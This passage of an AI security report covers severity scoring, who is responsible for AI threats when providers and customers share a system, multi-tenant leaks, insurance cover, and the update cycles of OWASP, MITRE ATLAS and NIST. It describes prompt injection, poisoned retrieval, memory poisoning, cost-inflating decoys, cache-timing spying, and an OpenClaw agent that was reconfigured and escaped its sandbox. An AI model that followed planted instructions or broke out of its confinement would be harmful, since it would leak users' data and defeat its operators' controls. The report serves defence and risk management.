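OWASP reports no test of whether different people give the same flaw the same AIVSS score, and its own examples suggest they might not. Under the scoring guide, an agent gets 0.5 for self-modification if it can change only its own instructions or settings, and 1 if it can change its tools or run code. Yet OWASP gives the online assistant with the altered goal a 1 because it "updates its own goal state". A scorer who followed the guide strictly would probably give it 0.5, which would lower its AIVSS score from 7.1 to 6.7 and its rating from high to medium.

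OWASP surveyed the project's contributors in December 2025 about which of the ten AIVSS risks were the most severe. It describes the results as "external validation", which overstates their independence, since the contributors helped to write the system. The average ratings of the ten risks were close together, with a spread of 31% of the scale. This doesn't show that the contributors agreed, because differences between individual ratings can cancel out in the averages.

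OWASP's lists rank manipulation of an agent's goals differently. In the survey, contributors placed it among the three most severe risks. It comes last in the AIVSS document, whose stated order is from most to least severe. In the separate Top 10 for agents, the matching entry, ASI01, comes first.

There is some evidence on how well CVSS ratings agree, though not from people scoring independently. Before rating their 56 attacks, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the AI systems score nine older software flaws that already had official ratings. The CVSS answers matched the official ones completely for seven of the nine. For one of the other two, the AI systems answered that an attacker needed no special account, but under the official rating, the attacker needs a highly privileged one. That difference alone raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8.

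Mansour Bahar and Wazan also tried Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree to determine how urgently a team should act. Only one of the nine sets of SSVC answers completely matched the official ratings. They attribute some differences to changes since those ratings were made, such as attackers no longer using a flaw. They still call the results "closely aligned", which describes the CVSS results much better than the SSVC ones. The flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the official CVSS scores may also have been in the AI systems' training data.

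Even if all scorers agreed, a high severity score would not mean that an attack was likely. Empirical Security (2026) reports that only about one in 40 published vulnerabilities is ever exploited. A company that fixes every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more may have to fix over half of all those published. Even if that half included every exploited vulnerability, only about one fix in 20 would be for a vulnerability that attackers use.

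Empirical Security produces an alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw. In the company's own results, the latest version scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the previous one, on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect prediction 1. EPSS covers only flaws with CVE numbers, so it can't help an organization judge a private assistant with too many permissions.

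OWASP has not reported a comparable test for AIVSS. To run one, OWASP would need to score many agents and later check whether attackers had succeeded more often against those with higher scores. Agreement between scorers is much easier to test. A company could ask two people to score the same 20 flaws separately and count how often they choose the same severity band. If they often disagree, the company should settle what the questions mean before it uses the scores to decide what to fix.

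## Who must deal with each threat when provider and customers share a system?

Whoever controls the part of a system where a threat arises usually has to deal with it. A severity score does not show who that is, so a customer can rate a leak in its provider's servers 9.5 out of 10 and still be unable to fix it. Cloud providers use shared responsibility models to divide security work between themselves and their customers, and similar models now exist for AI.

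### From cloud computing to AI

A company that runs software in its own data centre has to secure everything, from the building to the staff's passwords. When it moves to the cloud, the supplier takes over some of that work. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* explains that the division depends on the type of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the company rents computers and installs its own software. With platform as a service (PaaS), the supplier also runs the underlying software, and the company builds an application on it. With software as a service (SaaS), the company uses a finished application.

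Microsoft divides responsibility for securing an AI system by splitting the system into three layers. The platform consists of the model and the computers that run it. The application connects the model to users, documents and tools. Usage covers what people do with the application. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security.

A company that runs its own model on rented computers has to secure the model, the data and the application, while the provider secures the infrastructure. If it builds on a model that the provider hosts, it is responsible for its own application and how people use it. If it buys Microsoft's finished assistant, Copilot, it is still responsible for how staff use the service and for any data they provide or generate. Only Microsoft could fix the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot, but a customer that had restricted what its employees could open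 would have had less data at risk.

Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products because these need the least security expertise. This is reasonable advice for a small firm, though it also favours Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The firm hands both the work and control to the supplier, and the firm's files may still leak if the supplier makes a mistake.

A second model, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. The framework defines eight roles and five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model supply. Its main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

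In one of CoSAI's examples, a prompt injection attack makes a public chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. Four parties are accountable, each for a different component. The model's provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and has to document known weaknesses. The platform provider has to keep tenants' processes separate so the damage can't spread. The application developer should have checked the input and kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot could read and prepared for an incident.

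The two models assign some duties differently.

| Duty | Microsoft | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with the model's susceptibility to malicious input | Whoever runs the platform, by filtering inputs and outputs | The model's provider, which may be a different company from the one running it |
| Making tool use safe | Whoever builds the application | Mainly the supplier of the agent toolkit, with the application developer in support |
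| Classifying data | The customer, as part of governing its data | The data provider in the list of roles, but the deploying organisation in the chatbot example |
| Checking inputs | Both the platform and the application | Both the company serving the model and the application developer |

The difference in who is responsible for tools could matter most. Suppose a team builds an agent with a free toolkit, and the agent deletes customer records because nothing restricted its commands. The team should have prevented this under Microsoft's three layers, while CoSAI's roles give the primary duty to the toolkit's supplier. But volunteers who maintain a free toolkit have probably promised the team nothing, so the team needs to restrict the commands itself whichever model it follows. Microsoft also publishes a separate responsibility model for agents, which teams that use Azure should check.

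CoSAI partly breaks its own rule of one accountable party by requiring two roles to validate inputs. The rule still works if the two roles check for different things. For example, the company serving the model could reject malformed requests while the developer looks for planted instructions in documents. If nobody writes down this division, each may assume the other is looking for planted instructions.

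### Zhou and colleagues' model of a shared service

In the Microsoft and CoSAI models, the provider is a partner in defence. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, also consider dishonest providers and spying by other customers. They divide a hosted language-model service into five layers. In a public API, where an application sends requests to a model over the internet, the provider runs the first three layers and the developer runs the fourth.

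| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Model supply and customisation | Training data, the base model and versions fine-tuned for customers |
| 2. Inference runtime | The engine that schedules requests, stores intermediate results and runs the model on shared processors |
| 3. Interface and metering | Checks on who is calling, usage limits, the returned answers and the bill |
| 4. Context assembly | The application's code for combining instructions, questions, documents, memory and tool results into a prompt |
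| 5. Output and downstream use | Answers that people read and actions that tools carry out |

Five trust boundaries separate the parties.

| Boundary | Who might abuse it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between the client and the interface | A user, or a customer who fine-tunes the model | Someone copies part of the model by sending it many queries |
| Between tenants | Another customer of the same service | One customer works out what another has asked |
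| Inside the prompt | A user, or the author of a document or web page | A planted instruction overrides the developer's |
| Between customer and provider | The provider or a reseller | The customer pays for one model and gets a cheaper one |
| Between the provider and its suppliers | Someone who supplies data, models or software | A downloaded model runs malicious code when it loads |

The boundary between instructions and data in a prompt is unusual because both share one channel, so current models have no point at which to enforce it. A contract can make a party responsible for this boundary, but that party can't secure it as simply as a network engineer closes a port.

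The same layers occur in four forms of deployment. With a public API, the provider controls the first three layers and the customer sees only the interface. In a dedicated or private deployment, which is common in banks, hospitals and government, the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. In an intermediated deployment, a reseller passes requests on to a model that it says comes from a particular provider. In a decentralised or edge deployment, different parties' computers run different layers or pieces of the model.

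An attacker may also cross several boundaries in one application. Zhou and colleagues describe a retrieval application that uses a commercial model through a reseller. A planted web page makes the application send out its data, and another tenant learns its standing instructions from the shared cache. The reseller substitutes a cheaper model and overcounts the tokens, the small units of text customers pay for. The developer can do something about the web page, but only the provider can separate the tenants, and neither controls the reseller.

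### What researchers study, and what customers can use

Zhou and colleagues used this model to classify 120 studies from 2020 to 2026. Of these, 52 were about attacks, 18 were measurements or benchmarks, and 50 proposed defences. Behavioural integrity, meaning whether the model follows its provider's policy and the developer's instructions, came up in 53 studies (44.2%). Only 16 (13.3%) covered service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability.

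The real imbalance may be larger, because the researchers included only representative studies of behavioural integrity but tried to find every study on the other goals. The percentages do not show which threats do the most harm. Outsiders can test whether a model obeys a planted instruction more easily than they can inspect a provider's billing software.

Service integrity means that customers get the model they paid for and an honest bill. Zhou and colleagues define it with two conditions, which must hold for every request *x*. In slightly simplified notation:

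D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

c(x) = π(τ(x))

A model can answer the same question in different ways, so the first condition compares the range of answers from the actual service, S(x), with the range the contracted model would give, M\*(x). D measures the difference, and ε is a small tolerance for harmless variations between computers. In the second condition, c is the amount billed, τ is the number of tokens actually used, and π is the published price for that many tokens. The definition also requires that model files do nothing beyond the declared computation.

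A customer who sees only individual answers can't check either condition. Zhou and colleagues summarise a study by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who in mid-2024 tested 31 endpoints (addresses to which an application sends requests) from nine providers of Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the answers differed measurably from those of Meta's published versions. Customers using those 11 weren't getting quite the model they had chosen, but this doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because a compressed model or a configuration error could also change the answers.

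The test needs an original copy of the model, so customers of a closed model can only compare today's answers with earlier ones. They also can't use the test to check their bill, which is a growing problem with reasoning models because providers may charge for more than ten times as many hidden tokens as visible ones.

The results for defences are worse for customers. Ten of the 50 defences use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers from the provider, and none of them works without the provider's cooperation. Cryptographic inference lets the provider run the model without seeing the customer's text. PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with seven billion parameters, took about five minutes per token, so a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Hardware protection is much faster. It slowed most queries by less than 7% on one type of Nvidia processor, but customers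 can't switch it on or verify it unless the provider lets them.

Of the 20 defences against a dishonest or curious provider, customers can use six on their own. One is the comparison test. The other five change or remove sensitive words before the text leaves the company, or keep the sensitive part of the work on a local model. These five protect names better than meaning. For example, a law firm could remove both companies' names from a question about a merger but leave in enough detail for a reader to recognise the deal.

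Researchers also test defences less realistically than attacks. Of the attack and measurement studies, 64.3% included a service in commercial use, compared with 30.0% of the defence studies. Buyers should therefore ask whether a product's protection has worked on the service they use.

### Five threats in two deployments

The table applies the layers to five threats and assigns each task to the party that controls the relevant part of the system. When a customer hosts the model, the original provider is only the model's supplier.

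| Threat | Deployment | Provider or model supplier | Application developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Public API | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | Limits what a deceived model can read and do | Restricts staff access and approves risky actions |
| | Customer hosts | Trains the model and documents its weaknesses | Same as for the API | Same, and runs any filters around the model |
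| Corrupted model file | Public API | Checks files before loading them | Tests the model's answers | Asks what checks the provider makes |
| | Customer hosts | Publishes a way to verify the file | Checks the software that loads it | Verifies and scans the file |
| Leak between tenants | Public API | Separates customers in the engine and its caches | Separates its own customers' documents and logs | Decides what data to send |
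| | Customer hosts | Has no part in the running system | Same as for the API | Separates departments or outside users on the server |
| Runaway use | Public API | Limits requests and offers spending caps | Limits the agent's steps and tool calls | Sets a budget and watches the bill |
| | Customer hosts | Has no part in the running system | Same as for the API | Stops one user from occupying the whole machine |
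| Undisclosed change of model | Public API | Runs the agreed version and announces changes | Repeats its tests regularly | Puts the version in the contract |
| | Customer hosts | Labels new versions clearly | Tests each version before release | Chooses which version runs |

A company that hosts the model itself no longer shares the system with the provider's other customers and can choose which version to run. Hosting does little about prompt injection, because the model still reads outside text. The company also takes on work that the provider used to do. In one study that Zhou and colleagues summarise, researchers scanned Hugging Face and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. A company that downloads models needs somebody who can recognise such files.

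The party who pays for runaway use may not be the one who made the mistake. In the OverThink experiment, researchers put decoy problems into documents that a reasoning model retrieved. The answers stayed the same, but the model took up to 46 times as long on one set of questions. With a public API, the developer pays for the extra tokens, even if the documents came from a stranger's website.

None of the 50 defences was designed for attacks on availability and cost. Developers can still protect themselves with spending caps and limits on how many steps an agent can take, which are too simple to be the subject of many research papers.

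### OWASP advice that the reader may be unable to follow

OWASP wrote its language-model list for readers who don't all control the same things. A developer can follow all of Steve Wilson's advice on read-only tools, limited permissions and human approval. The security chief of a hospital that bought a finished assistant can follow it only if the supplier provides the necessary settings.

The developer also cannot apply some of the technical remedies for the listed threats. The table combines Wilson's advice with the defences and restrictions that Zhou and colleagues describe.

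| OWASP entry | Possible remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Train the model to put the developer's instructions above outside text | Whoever trains the model |
| Prompt injection | Enforce fixed rules on tool calls outside the model | The application developer |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Use differential privacy when fine-tuning on personal data | Whoever does the fine-tuning, usually the provider |
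| Excessive agency | Use read-only tools and the user's own permissions | The application developer |
| Supply chain | Scan model files before loading them | Whoever loads the files |
| Unbounded consumption, which includes copying the model | Withhold the detailed probabilities that make copying easier | Whoever runs the interface |

The list would be more useful to readers who can't change the model if it stated, for each remedy, how much control over the system it requires. Customers could then ask the supplier about the remedies they can't apply themselves.

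A developer who uses someone else's model still has useful options, since developers or customers can deploy 20 of the 50 defences on their own. Many of these are filters that use a model to recognise malicious text, so an attacker may be able to deceive the filter too. Nasr and colleagues, whom Zhou and colleagues cite, tested 12 defences and got past all of them by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most of the 12 had reported success rates near zero.

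CaMeL is a more robust alternative. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model processes the untrusted documents but can't choose any tools, so a planted instruction can't add a step to the program. This limits what the assistant can do. It could summarise an e-mail and save the summary, but it couldn't "do whatever Anna's e-mail asks", because the steps would depend on the untrusted text.

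### Sharing an inference engine

Responsibility is harder to divide when several customers share a system, because one customer's safety may depend on how someone else separates them. Customers may share the engine that runs the model, an index of documents, or the container in which an application runs, which is a package holding the program and the files and settings it needs.

An inference engine keeps intermediate results from earlier prompts and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same text, which lets it reply sooner. When customers share this cache, the reply time can show whether someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker can use this to test guesses about another customer's prompt, which might contain a firm's standing instructions or details about a patient.

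*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, one of the studies that Zhou and colleagues review, tested 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024. It detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users. In experiments with popular open-source engines, other researchers reconstructed users' prompts. The audit shows that commercial services had the cache sharing this attack requires. It does not show that anyone stole a customer's prompt or that the same providers still share their caches.

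A provider can stop this leak by giving each customer a separate cache, but it then loses most of the time saved by sharing. SafeKV shares only the results that a detector classifies as harmless. In its developers' tests, it blocked more than 94% of timing attacks on average and processed up to 2.66 times as much work as an engine with a separate cache for every user.

SafeKV's protection depends on its detector, which might label a sentence harmless when a customer would not. Nobody has tested the detector against an attacker who tries to make it mislabel text. SafeKV is also the only one of the 50 defences aimed at people who spy on other users through timing or network traffic. A customer with very sensitive prompts should therefore ask for a separate cache or a dedicated deployment, and expect to pay more.

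A dedicated deployment doesn't prevent every leak of this kind. Weiss and colleagues studied assistants that sent their answers one encrypted token at a time. The size of each packet revealed the length of the token, and the researchers used these lengths alone to reconstruct 29% of the answers and identify the topic of 55%. An attacker can do this by watching the network, without being a tenant, so the provider has to change how it sends the answers.

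### Sharing a document index

Suppose a software company sells an assistant to 200 law firms and keeps all their documents in one search index. Each document is labeled with the firm that owns it, and the search component should return only documents from the user's own firm. If the developer forgets to check the label in one part of the program, a lawyer may see a rival firm's advice in an answer, even if nobody has attacked the system.

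Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced retrieval systems to reveal their stored documents, and other work that turned embeddings back into text close to the original. A company that stores only embeddings with an outside supplier has therefore not hidden its documents from that supplier. The retrieval experiments didn't test any service in commercial use and weren't designed to measure how often one tenant's documents reach another.

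One tenant might also manipulate other tenants' answers if they share an index and the search component returns the documents it adds to everyone. In the PoisonedRAG experiment, adding five malicious texts per target question to a collection of millions of documents produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

The developer can give each tenant a separate index. This makes it less dangerous to forget to restrict a search to one tenant, but it requires more storage and maintenance. None of the 50 defences separates tenants this way, so a developer would have to measure the overhead on its own system. If tenants share an index, the search component should apply the restriction before any text reaches the model. Telling the model not to mention other firms' documents would be much weaker, since they would already be in its prompt.

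### Sharing an application container

The third kind of sharing is common on model hubs, which are websites where developers publish models and applications for others to use. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They looked for known weaknesses in the separation between applications and found none. But within an application, all three platforms lacked proper isolation between users. Different people's requests could share a container and its logs, and the platforms didn't delete temporary files between sessions.

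A user might upload a medical document, and the application might leave a copy that a later user's request could reach through a flaw in the program. The platform has separated the application from other applications, but the application's developer has to separate its users from each other. Many users probably don't know that anyone needs to do this.

Some platforms also exposed logs to other users. Hugging Face hid the log button from everyone except an application's developer, but other users could still read the logs of public applications. Replicate left logs open, though only people who had a long random identifier could find them. ModelScope restricted its logs to administrators.

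The researchers used an automated tool to find programs that might write confidential material to these logs. It flagged 936 applications for passwords, access keys and similar secrets, but the researchers checked 500 of the flagged cases by hand and confirmed only 94 leaks. If the rest were similar, the true number would be about 176. The phrase "thousands of apps leaking credentials" in the paper's abstract fits a different finding, that 4,846 applications had access keys written directly into their code or container files.

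The tool also found 9,372 applications that appeared to log what users typed, including 5,755 that appeared to log prompts for a language model and 62 that appeared to log personal medical information. The researchers didn't report checking these figures manually, and they identified the kind of data from labels in the programs, not from users' entries. The figures therefore show what the applications were set up to record, not how many patients had their details exposed.

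Gu and colleagues reported the flaws to the platforms and developers. They advise people with sensitive data to inspect an application's code and make a private copy of the application. A private copy gives the user a separate container, but somebody has to pay for the computing, and applications with tens of gigabytes of model data can be slow to start. Few patients or office workers could inspect the code. The platform can help far more people by closing the logs and masking secrets, and developers can easily delete temporary files.

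### Do the catalogues mention tenancy?

OWASP's list covers leaks between customers most clearly in its entry on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which includes one customer learning about another's documents. MITRE's technique for data leakage includes information from other users, and NIST's index has a class for leaks from user interactions. A tester can learn from these descriptions what might leak, but still has to find out what the customers share.

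The same entry can therefore cover faults that need different fixes. Gu and colleagues match secrets and prompts in open logs to OWASP's entries on sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage. A chatbot that reveals its instructions in conversation would also fall under system prompt leakage. A developer might respond to that by changing the prompt or filtering the answers, but neither would close the logs.

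Cache timing is even easier to overlook, because the engine can leak information through the speed of its replies while the model works correctly. NIST's taxonomy leaves conventional attacks on servers and platforms to other catalogues, so a company that tests only the model's answers could finish testing without examining the cache.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including OWASP's 2025 list, ATLAS and the EU's AI Act, with their own security goals. They credited OWASP's list with covering the confidentiality of user data because it has an entry on sensitive information disclosure. The list may still miss some ways one tenant can spy on another, since the comparison was by goal and not by trust boundary.

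They also found that none of the seven requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used. A company that follows all seven could still be paying for the wrong model. It can ask the provider for a fixed model version, detailed usage records and a description of what tenants share, but it needs the contract to guarantee them.

### Who pays when the duty is unclear?

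The organisation that deals with the public may have to pay first, whoever caused the problem. CoSAI mentions a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay $812.02 after its chatbot gave a customer the wrong policy on bereavement fares. Whether the airline could recover such a loss from a supplier would depend on their contract.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to cover some customers' claims, mainly over intellectual property and the model's output. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, explain that these promises are narrow because providers won't accept unlimited liability for everything customers build. A company whose agent pays a false invoice can't count on the model's provider to refund the money.

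Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, many of them from OWASP's lists, with 26 insurance products, standard types of policy and exclusions. They found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations of a threat and a product, and sorted those 461 into three groups.

| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer publicly claims to cover the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
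| The policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes it | 127 | 27.5% |
| The policy or endorsement excludes it | 91 | 19.7% |

The researchers relied mostly on marketing material and public filings, not signed policies, and they regard the 52.7% as an upper limit. The figure also depends on how finely the catalogues divide threats. For example, the catalogues count prompt injection and indirect prompt injection separately, although Leung and colleagues say the two almost always occur together for insurance purposes. The 52.7% therefore doesn't mean that an insurer would pay about half of all claims.

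Suppose a planted e-mail makes a company's assistant send project files to a competitor. The company might claim on its cyber insurance, which may cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system. The insurer could reply that nobody broke in, because the e-mail arrived normally and the assistant had permission to read the files. The company could answer that it never authorised a stranger to direct the assistant. The result would depend on the policy's wording and the court.

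General liability insurance might not help, because insurers in the United States have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. A specialised AI policy could fill the gap, and insurers say that eight of the products in the study cover the disclosure of sensitive information. Leung and colleagues think cyber insurance will probably remain the main cover for prompt injection, with AI policies paying for losses it doesn't cover. They advise companies to have unclear policy wording changed before a loss occurs.

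According to Leung and colleagues, existing insurance policies neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude attacks that run up costs. They say the same of agents with the "lethal trifecta", three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an injected prompt. They argue that a company should first remove one of the three properties, and that insurers should examine an agent's design before offering cover.

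Wide insurance cover is also poor evidence that a threat is common. In a companion study, members of the same team compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, but the researchers found no recorded incident of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, yet only three products claimed to cover it. Drift may be more common than this suggests, since a slow decline in a model's performance rarely makes the news.

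Insurers have the most trouble with failures that affect many customers at once. They can usually pay for one company's fire because most other policyholders don't have a fire at the same time. If thousands of companies depend on the same model and a faulty update makes it give dangerous answers, they may all claim in the same week. None of the products Leung and colleagues examined covers this combined loss, and they expect that customers would not accept a premium high enough to pay for it.

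A company can reduce its own exposure by arranging a second model provider. This helps only if the second provider has enough capacity and the application works with its model, so the company should test the switch in advance.

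## How are the catalogues kept current?

NIST issues dated editions of its taxonomy and posts corrections between them, OWASP replaces each list with a new edition, and MITRE publishes numbered releases of ATLAS several times a year. A contract or insurance policy that cites a catalogue entry by number should also name the version, because a later version may use the same number for a different threat.

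### Editions and releases

NIST changes its catalogue least often. The second edition came out 14 months after the first, and the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues lists only small changes since then. On 1 April 2025, NIST uploaded a corrected file with updated author affiliations and better text descriptions of the figures. On 3 June it reported an error on page x of the front matter but left the correction for a future revision. An auditor who cites a class by number can expect colleagues to find the same class under that number a year later. But the edition has no examples from after early 2025, so readers have to fit newer attacks, such as those on OpenClaw, into its existing classes.

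OWASP published its language-model list in November 2024 and left it unchanged for more than 20 months, though it published a separate list for agents in that time. The replacement, published in August 2026, changed the order, some of the names and the scope of several entries all at once.

MITRE ATLAS lists updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, or about four a year. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported that MITRE had moved to monthly releases. MITRE has also replaced version numbers such as 5.4.0 with the year and month of release.

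*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, on the training site CyberDefenders, lists 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026, as the current release of ATLAS. In August, EC-Council, a company that certifies security staff, still gave the same totals for tactics and case studies. MITRE may have missed its monthly release schedule over the summer, or EC-Council may have copied figures from May.

### How ATLAS has grown

The table covers ATLAS at its launch and from version 5.0.0 onward. The launch figures come from MITRE's (2021) release note, and the November 2025 figures come from Vectra AI.

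| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 13 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first four years and another 35 in the eight months to May 2026. Vectra AI takes this as a sign that threats are evolving faster, and it may be right, but MITRE also had more people writing entries. It started its Secure AI project in 2024, and 16 organisations contributed to the phase that ended in April 2026. They included five banks, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with new techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than ten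 mitigations. These overlap with the increases in the table, so adding them to the totals would count some entries twice.

A single collaboration, with Zenity, added 15 entries on agents: seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. Three of the sub-techniques fall under one technique, in which an attacker finds out how an agent is configured. MITRE dates the release to September 2025, while Vectra AI calls it the October update and counts 14 additions.

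MITRE's data file for May 2026 lists 101 ATLAS techniques, not counting sub-techniques, which is a fifth more than the 84 of November 2025. EC-Council gives a figure of 170, but that includes sub-techniques, so comparing it with the 84 would wrongly suggest that ATLAS had doubled in six months.

Between September 2025 and May 2026, the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS rose by about half, while the number of mitigations rose by about a third. One mitigation can work against many techniques, so the slower growth in mitigations doesn't prove that defenders are falling behind. But a team that checks ATLAS every month will find new attacks more often than new mitigations.

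### From submission to entry

Anyone can send MITRE a case study or comments on existing entries, and organisations can report incidents through its sharing scheme. Companies can work on the matrix directly by joining MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which runs Secure AI. According to Cunningham and Dotter, Secure AI also built new workflows for outsiders to propose techniques and mitigations.

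Neither their post nor the OpenClaw report explains who reviews a proposal or on what grounds MITRE might reject it. The published entries suggest that a proposal must include evidence, because even the lowest maturity level requires somebody to have made the technique work. They also suggest that it must describe something the attacker does, so a complaint that an assistant is unreliable would not become a technique.

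A report of one attack can add both a case study and a technique to a catalogue. In the SesameOp case, attackers sent commands to compromised computers through the programming interface (API) of a legitimate AI assistant service, so the traffic looked like ordinary use of AI. Zenity contributed to the case study, which records the whole attack, and to a new technique called AI Service API. Testers can use the technique for any attack that exploits such an interface. Vectra AI dates the case study to late 2025, but Zenity presents it as part of the first ATLAS update of 2026. The release number is needed to settle the date and measure how fast MITRE works.

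### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE can also start an investigation itself, as it did when people began using OpenClaw in large numbers and researchers reported several serious security problems within days. The four cases it examined date from 25 January to 3 February 2026. MITRE published its report on 9 February, 15 days after the first case.

The investigators broke each attack into steps and looked for a technique that matched each one. In one case, a user's click on a malicious link let an attacker change the agent's settings so that it stopped asking for confirmation. The agent then broke out of its enclosed environment and ran commands on the host computer. The closest techniques in MITRE's table are User Execution: Malicious Link, Modify AI Agent Configuration and Escape to Host.

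The flaw behind this case is also listed as CVE-2026-25253, and OpenClaw users can look up the affected versions in that record. The ATLAS techniques are more useful to someone building a different agent, who can check whether a link could change that agent's settings too.

MITRE then drew all four attacks in one graph to see which techniques recurred. The investigation produced four numbered case studies, AML.CS0048 to AML.CS0051, and seven new techniques. The report lists 14 techniques in a table but does not say which seven are new. At least six of the 14 were already in ATLAS by September 2025, including AI Agent Context Poisoning and Modify AI Agent Configuration. Escape to Host was probably new, since Vectra AI lists it among the additions in version 5.4.0, from February 2026. The same release added Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, which fits the case in which researchers put a malicious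 add-on in a public registry.

MITRE calls the seven techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but it also writes that attackers or researchers had used all the techniques elsewhere. "Unique" probably means new to ATLAS, so the label is not a reason for a company that uses another agent to skip them.

The investigation was fast partly because MITRE and Zenity had added entries on memory, configuration and tools months earlier, in September 2025, and the investigators could file much of what they saw under them. The investigators also published before they had a mitigation for every technique. That was sensible because people were already installing the agent, and publishing early at least let them see where they had no recommended protection.

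### How long does a new threat take to appear?

The delays are much longer when a threat doesn't attract this kind of attention. Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection in February 2023. In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outside content could plant false memories in ChatGPT that would affect the user's later conversations. The table measures the delays from these two demonstrations. If somebody showed either attack earlier, the true delay is longer.

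| Threat | OWASP | ATLAS | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection, shown in February 2023 | August 2023, in the first language-model list (about 5 months) | By November 2023 (within 9 months) | January 2024 (about 10 months) |
| Poisoning of an assistant's memory, shown in May 2024 | February 2025, in the taxonomy of threats to agents (about 9 months) | September 2025 (about 16 months) | No separate class in the March 2025 edition |

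OWASP was first both times, but two threats are too few to show that it is generally faster. Its first language-model list happened to come out a few months after the first demonstration. The result also depends on which OWASP publications count. If only ranked lists do, the delay for memory poisoning is 19 months, because it first entered one in December 2025, as ASI06 in the list for agents. The language-model list did not cover it until August 2026, when OWASP widened the prompt injection entry to include instructions that persist in memory. According to Invicti, an injection stored this way can affect every later session that reads it, while an ordinary one ends with the conversation.

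MITRE updated ATLAS in October 2024 and in March, April and August 2025 before it added memory poisoning, so the publishing schedule does not explain the delay. It added the entry when it worked with a company that specialises in agents. More frequent releases will therefore shorten such delays only if somebody has written the entries.

NIST had the least opportunity to add planted memories, because its second edition came out ten months after Rehberger's demonstration and a long document takes time to write and review. In the meantime, a tester can record a planted memory as indirect prompt injection, but that label doesn't show that the instruction remains after the attacker's document is gone. Anyone cleaning up after the attack needs to know this, because deleting the document would not remove the instruction.

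A company whose assistant remembers things between sessions should have been testing that memory in the summer of 2024. To learn of this need in time, it would have had to follow researchers' own reports as well as the catalogues.

### What happens to old numbers

OWASP numbers threats by rank, so when a revision moves a threat up or down, that threat gets a new number and its old number goes to another threat. "LLM07" meant system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition and means misinformation in the 2026 edition. A developer who reads "LLM07" in a test report based on the 2025 edition and looks it up in the 2026 edition will try to fix the wrong problem.

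Vectra AI's crosswalk covers ATLAS updates up to February 2026, but its numbers for three of the four OWASP entries come from the 2023 list, and it doesn't give the edition.

| Threat | Number in Vectra AI's crosswalk | What that number means in 2025 | What that number means in 2026 | Where the threat belongs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | LLM03 | Supply chain | Excessive agency | LLM05 |
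| Supply chain | LLM05 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning | LLM04 |
| Model theft | LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling | LLM06 |

The crosswalk's fourth entry, prompt injection, is still correct only because prompt injection has been first in every edition of the list. A reader who used the other rows' numbers to look up entries in the 2026 list would find the wrong ones and get no warning, because every number still exists.

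Widening an entry makes trends unreliable, even when the reader has matched the old entry to its replacement. In 2026, system prompt leakage became hidden context exposure, which Invicti notes also covers the descriptions of an assistant's tools. Suppose a company recorded 12 cases of system prompt leakage in 2025 and 20 cases of hidden context exposure in 2026. If nine of the 20 involved only tool descriptions, the company had 11 cases of the old kind, slightly fewer than in 2025.

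Because voters were judging a broader threat, the entry's fall from seventh to eighth place doesn't show that they worried less about leaked system prompts. OWASP also rates cases under the new entry from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker could do with the exposed material. A company should reread its old findings before moving them to the new entry, because a prompt that contained a password deserves a much higher rating than one that contained only a greeting.

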